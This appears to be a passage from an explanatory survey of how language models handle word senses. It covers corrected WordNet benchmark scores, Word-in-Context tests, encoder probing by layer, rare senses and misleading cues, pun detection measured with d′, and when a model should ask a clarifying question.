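| | Original | 2022 | New | New, merged senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
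| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 93.9 |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 76.6 |

The top three models score too closely to rank. They reach about 92% on the 2022 labels, which Meconi and colleagues also used to score their expert. The expert's lead of nearly nine points over GPT-4o has apparently disappeared with these models, though the samples and prompts differ.

The new labels favour GPT-5.5 somewhat, because lexicographers never saw the items where it agreed with a wrong label, so errors in its favour went uncorrected. But Claude Fable 5, which was released after the items were selected, gained 3.3 points from the new labels, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. The corrections therefore don't just reflect GPT-5.5's answers, though different models may share some mistakes.

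Many of the disputed distinctions are very fine. WordNet has one sense of "week" for any seven consecutive days and another for seven days starting on Sunday. It also separates "however" meaning "despite that" from "however" meaning "by contrast". In a sample of 100 words, WordNet had 4.44 senses per word, while five professional dictionaries averaged 3.24. All three lexicographers agreed on only 124 of the 363 flagged items. No model can be expected to score 100% on distinctions that experts can't reproduce.

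Philippov and colleagues took their merged senses from a dictionary for language learners that they had developed before this study. Merging senses can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so some improvement is automatic. Always choosing the most frequent sense is 61.6% accurate before merging and 76.6% after, which is 39% fewer errors. GPT-5.5's errors fall by about 70%, from 4.4% of items to 1.3%, so a larger share of its mistakes are confusions between closely related senses. Three public groupings of WordNet senses, made by other researchers, also raised the leading models' scores on the flagged items, from about 66% to between 78% and 81%.

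All these scores come from models that were given the list of senses. Philippov and colleagues describe the scores as upper bounds on what the same models would achieve if they had to produce the dictionary senses themselves.

### Judging sameness without a list

In a different test, called Word-in-Context, a model reads two sentences and judges whether a word has the same meaning in both. The test provides no list of senses, so the model also has to guess how fine a distinction counts. For example, "club" can refer to a social club in one sentence and a decision-making body in the other. Both are organised groups of people, so a person might answer "same" where a model answers "different".

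In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families with and without a list of senses. With broad senses and no written reasoning, the list raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 81.0%. With WordNet's fine-grained senses, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 71.9%.

The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, shows where the difficulty lies. When it had to choose between broad senses in a single sentence, it was right 96.6% of the time. Suppose that a word has two senses and that the model's errors in two sentences are independent. It then judges sameness correctly if it gets both senses right or both wrong:

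0.966² + 0.034² ≈ 0.934

Its actual accuracy was 93.9% with the list and 85.5% without it. Comparing two sentences therefore seems to add little difficulty when the model is given the senses to distinguish. But the list also supplies the word's possible meanings, so the gain may not come only from showing how fine the distinctions should be.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning raised average accuracy with broad senses but lowered it slightly with fine ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that explaining makes a model focus on small differences between the sentences that don't change the word's sense.

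### Encoders without special training

A model's internal vectors can also be used to identify which sense of a word is meant. Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) tested this in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?* with BERT and three other bidirectional models, each with 12 layers. For each sense of a word, they averaged the word's vectors over labelled examples, then assigned every new use to the sense with the closest average. The models received no extra training.

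DeBERTa-v3-base did best, with 71% correct at layers 7 and 8 on SemCor, a collection of texts labelled with WordNet senses. Its last layer reached only 55%. On example sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English, layer 7 reached 90%. Testing only the last layer would have seriously underestimated what the model represents. Last-layer vectors were also a poor guide to chat models' judgments.

To explain the gap between 71% and 90%, Teglia and colleagues first ruled out unequal numbers of examples. With five examples per sense, the scores were still 71% and 88%. They also ruled out finer sense distinctions, because the words had about as many senses in SemCor (2.82 on average) as in the Oxford data (2.93). But the number of senses doesn't show how fine the distinctions are. "Week" and "bank" each have two senses, but both senses of "week" are seven-day periods, while a "bank" can be a lender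 or a riverside.

Their explanation is that SemCor's examples of different senses resemble one another more. At layer 7, uses with different senses had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 in SemCor and 0.18 in the Oxford data. But these similarities come from the same vectors as the scores, so they partly restate the result. SemCor's similarities could be high because the sentences are alike, because the senses are close, or because DeBERTa's vectors don't capture the difference.

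### Rare senses and misleading cues

Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, reviews evidence that models do worse on a word's less common senses. In a translation benchmark built around ambiguous words, GPT-4 produced a suitable translation about 70% of the time on average, and about 60% in some languages. Another test replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one but kept the original senses as options. GPT-4's accuracy was about 56%, compared with about 70% when it could see the real word. Knowing the word, and perhaps which of its senses is most common, evidently helps GPT-4 choose the right sense.

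Newer models make fewer errors, which limits how large this weakness can be. In Philippov and colleagues' corrected test, the most frequent sense is right for 61.6% of the items, and a less common sense is right for the other 38.4%. GPT-5.5 got 4.4% of all items wrong, so even if every error fell on the less common senses, it was right on at least 88% of those items. It could still get a very rare sense wrong every time without much effect on this figure.

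Choosing the more common sense is reasonable when the context gives no clue. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) examined "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation ("you must leave") or a conclusion ("you must be tired"). Larger models trained on general text leaned toward each word's more frequent sense, but only when the context didn't show which sense was meant.

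A misleading cue can turn this reasonable preference into an error. Suppose that people use "bank" for a lender nine times as often as for a riverside, and that "muddy" is 30 times as likely to occur with the riverside sense as with the lender sense. For "the muddy bank", the odds of lender to riverside are then 9 to 30, so the riverside has a probability of 77%. Now take "She dropped her cheque on the muddy bank". If "cheque" is ten times as likely to occur with the lender sense, simply multiplying the odds gives 90 to 30, which raises the lender's probability to 75%. A reader would still choose the riverside, because only "muddy" describes the bank.

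One of GPT-4o's serious errors may have happened this way. In a sentence from Meconi and colleagues' test, a stranger "started to cross the street" just as a huge van roared through the intersection. GPT-4o chose the sense of "start" meaning to jump in surprise. The van makes that sense more plausible, but the grammar rules it out.

*LANE* (2025) reports more generally that encoder models often rely on the meaning of the whole sentence instead of the particular word. They disambiguated more accurately after training on sentences that differ only in the marked word. To measure the effect of misleading cues directly, researchers could write each sentence in four versions, using a common or a rare sense, with or without a word that suggests the wrong sense. If rare senses and misleading cues compound each other, the misleading word should reduce accuracy more when the correct sense is rare.

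### Having, noticing and reporting two senses

When a model receives "They met at the bank", both senses of "bank" may be active in its vectors. It may also detect that the sentence allows both senses and be able to act on this. It may then report the ambiguity by naming both senses or asking which one is meant.

A model can have one of these abilities without the other. An image generator that draws an animal and a baseball bat seems to have both senses of "bat" active, but nothing suggests that it detects a conflict. Conversely, a model asked what "bank" could mean can list two senses from its general knowledge, even if only one was active when it first processed the sentence.

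The tests described so far measure none of the three. A model scores well on them by picking the right sense, whether or not another was ever active. Evidence that both senses are active has to come from inside the model. Hanna and Mueller, for example, found features in Pythia-70M for two readings of a sentence.

Puns are useful here because choosing only one sense is a mistake. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest", in which "interest" means both enthusiasm and money. It also describes a measure of ambiguity that Kao and colleagues proposed in 2016, the entropy of the two meanings given the sentence's words, which is highest when both are equally likely. "They met at the bank" could also score highly, though it isn't a pun. In the pun, "banker" supports one meaning and "lost" the other, whereas "They met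 at the" favors neither. Kao and colleagues therefore needed a second measure, distinctiveness, which is how far different words support the two meanings.

### Puns with pictures

In *I See What You Did There* (April 2026), Xu, Sheng and colleagues tested 445 puns on 11 models that accept images. About half of the puns depend on words that sound alike, and the rest on homographs. In one, an electric fan waves a glow stick above the caption "I'm a big fan of yours".

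They also made 890 non-puns in two ways. One replaces the pun word with a plain description of its meaning, as if the caption said "admirer" instead of "fan". The other puts an unrelated object, such as a chair, in the caption and in a new picture, where it performs the same action. A model that recognises puns by their playful style should wrongly accept many of these as puns.

For homographs, GPT-5.1 gave these results on three versions of the task:

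| | Puns accepted | Non-puns rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether it is a pun | 95.6% | 24.3% |
| Also identify the words involved | 87.6% | 69.5% |
| Also explain both meanings | 75.7% | 87.8% |

The 95.6% in the first row sounds impressive, but a model that always answered "pun" would score 100%. GPT-5.1 also accepted 75.7% of the non-puns. There are two non-puns for every pun, so when it answered "pun" it was right only

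0.956 / (0.956 + 2 × 0.757) ≈ 39%

of the time, compared with 33% for always giving that answer. The wording of the question mattered as well. When Xu and colleagues asked whether the example was not a pun, GPT-5.1 rejected 44% of the non-puns instead of 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had an even stronger bias toward "pun" in the basic task.

Asking for an explanation could simply have made GPT-5.1 more cautious. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate caution from ability, using

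d′ = z(puns accepted) − z(non-puns accepted)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A model that can't tell the two apart has a d′ of 0, however readily it answers "pun". GPT-5.1's d′ was about 1.0 in the basic task and 1.9 when it had to explain both meanings. It therefore became better at distinguishing puns from non-puns, as well as more cautious.

Some of its apparent errors may be defensible. If the first kind of non-pun keeps the original picture, it still shows an electric fan behaving like an enthusiast, and a person could reasonably see a pun on "fan" even though the caption says "admirer".

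The basic task is meant to test whether the model notices both meanings, but its result is weak evidence because the model tends to accept almost anything playful. The explanation task also tests whether the model can name both meanings. Neither task shows that both senses of "fan" were active when the model processed the word. The picture supplies the machine sense and the caption suggests the enthusiast sense, so the model could work out each meaning from a different source and combine them only when it answers.

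### Puns in text

Text puns avoid this problem because a single written word has to supply both meanings. *PunGraph* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a pun and the word it depends on. For a homograph, the model had to state both senses, and an answer counted as correct only if both were similar enough to the reference explanations. The puns came from an existing 2017 collection and a new one, taken from pun websites, that has 679 homographic puns.

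This tests whether a model can explain both senses, not whether it can detect a pun, because every sentence contains one and the prompt names the word to explain. Su and colleagues also record how often the model gets at least one of the two senses right. Comparing this with the stricter score, which requires both, would show how often a model gets only one right.

They report that dictionary definitions help small models explain puns, but they describe giving the definitions only for answers they had already classed as wrong. If they used the reference explanations to decide which answers were wrong, the second attempt could only raise the score, and a retry without definitions might have raised it too.

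### Listing readings and asking questions

A writer intends both senses in a pun, but more often the writer intends only one and the reader can't tell which. The best response may then be to list the possibilities or ask. Liu and colleagues published an early test of this, AmbiEnt, in 2023. It has 1,645 examples in which an ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "She was near water" follows from "She stood on the bank" only if the bank is a riverside. Human judges accepted 32% of the readings that GPT-4 wrote out, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

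GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. The prompt also told it there was an ambiguity to resolve, so this was another test of reporting. CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark, came closer to testing whether models notice ambiguity by themselves. Models had to decide whether a request needed clarification before asking a question about it, and the chat models of the time did poorly.

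Asking a question without any prompting is good evidence of noticing, but failing to ask is weak evidence against it. A model might notice both senses and judge one so likely that a question would waste the user's time. If the likelier sense has probability p, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as asking a question. If the lender sense of "bank" has a probability of 0.7, the expected harm of answering with that sense is 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 1 for asking, so the model should ask. At a probability of 0.95, the expected harm of answering falls to 0.5, so the model should answer.

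A fair test would therefore specify how serious a mistake would be. It would also pair each ambiguous request, such as "Find me a picture of a bat", with a clear one, such as "Find me a picture of a baseball bat". Without the clear requests, a model could do well by always asking what the user means, just as it can detect nearly every pun by calling everything a pun.
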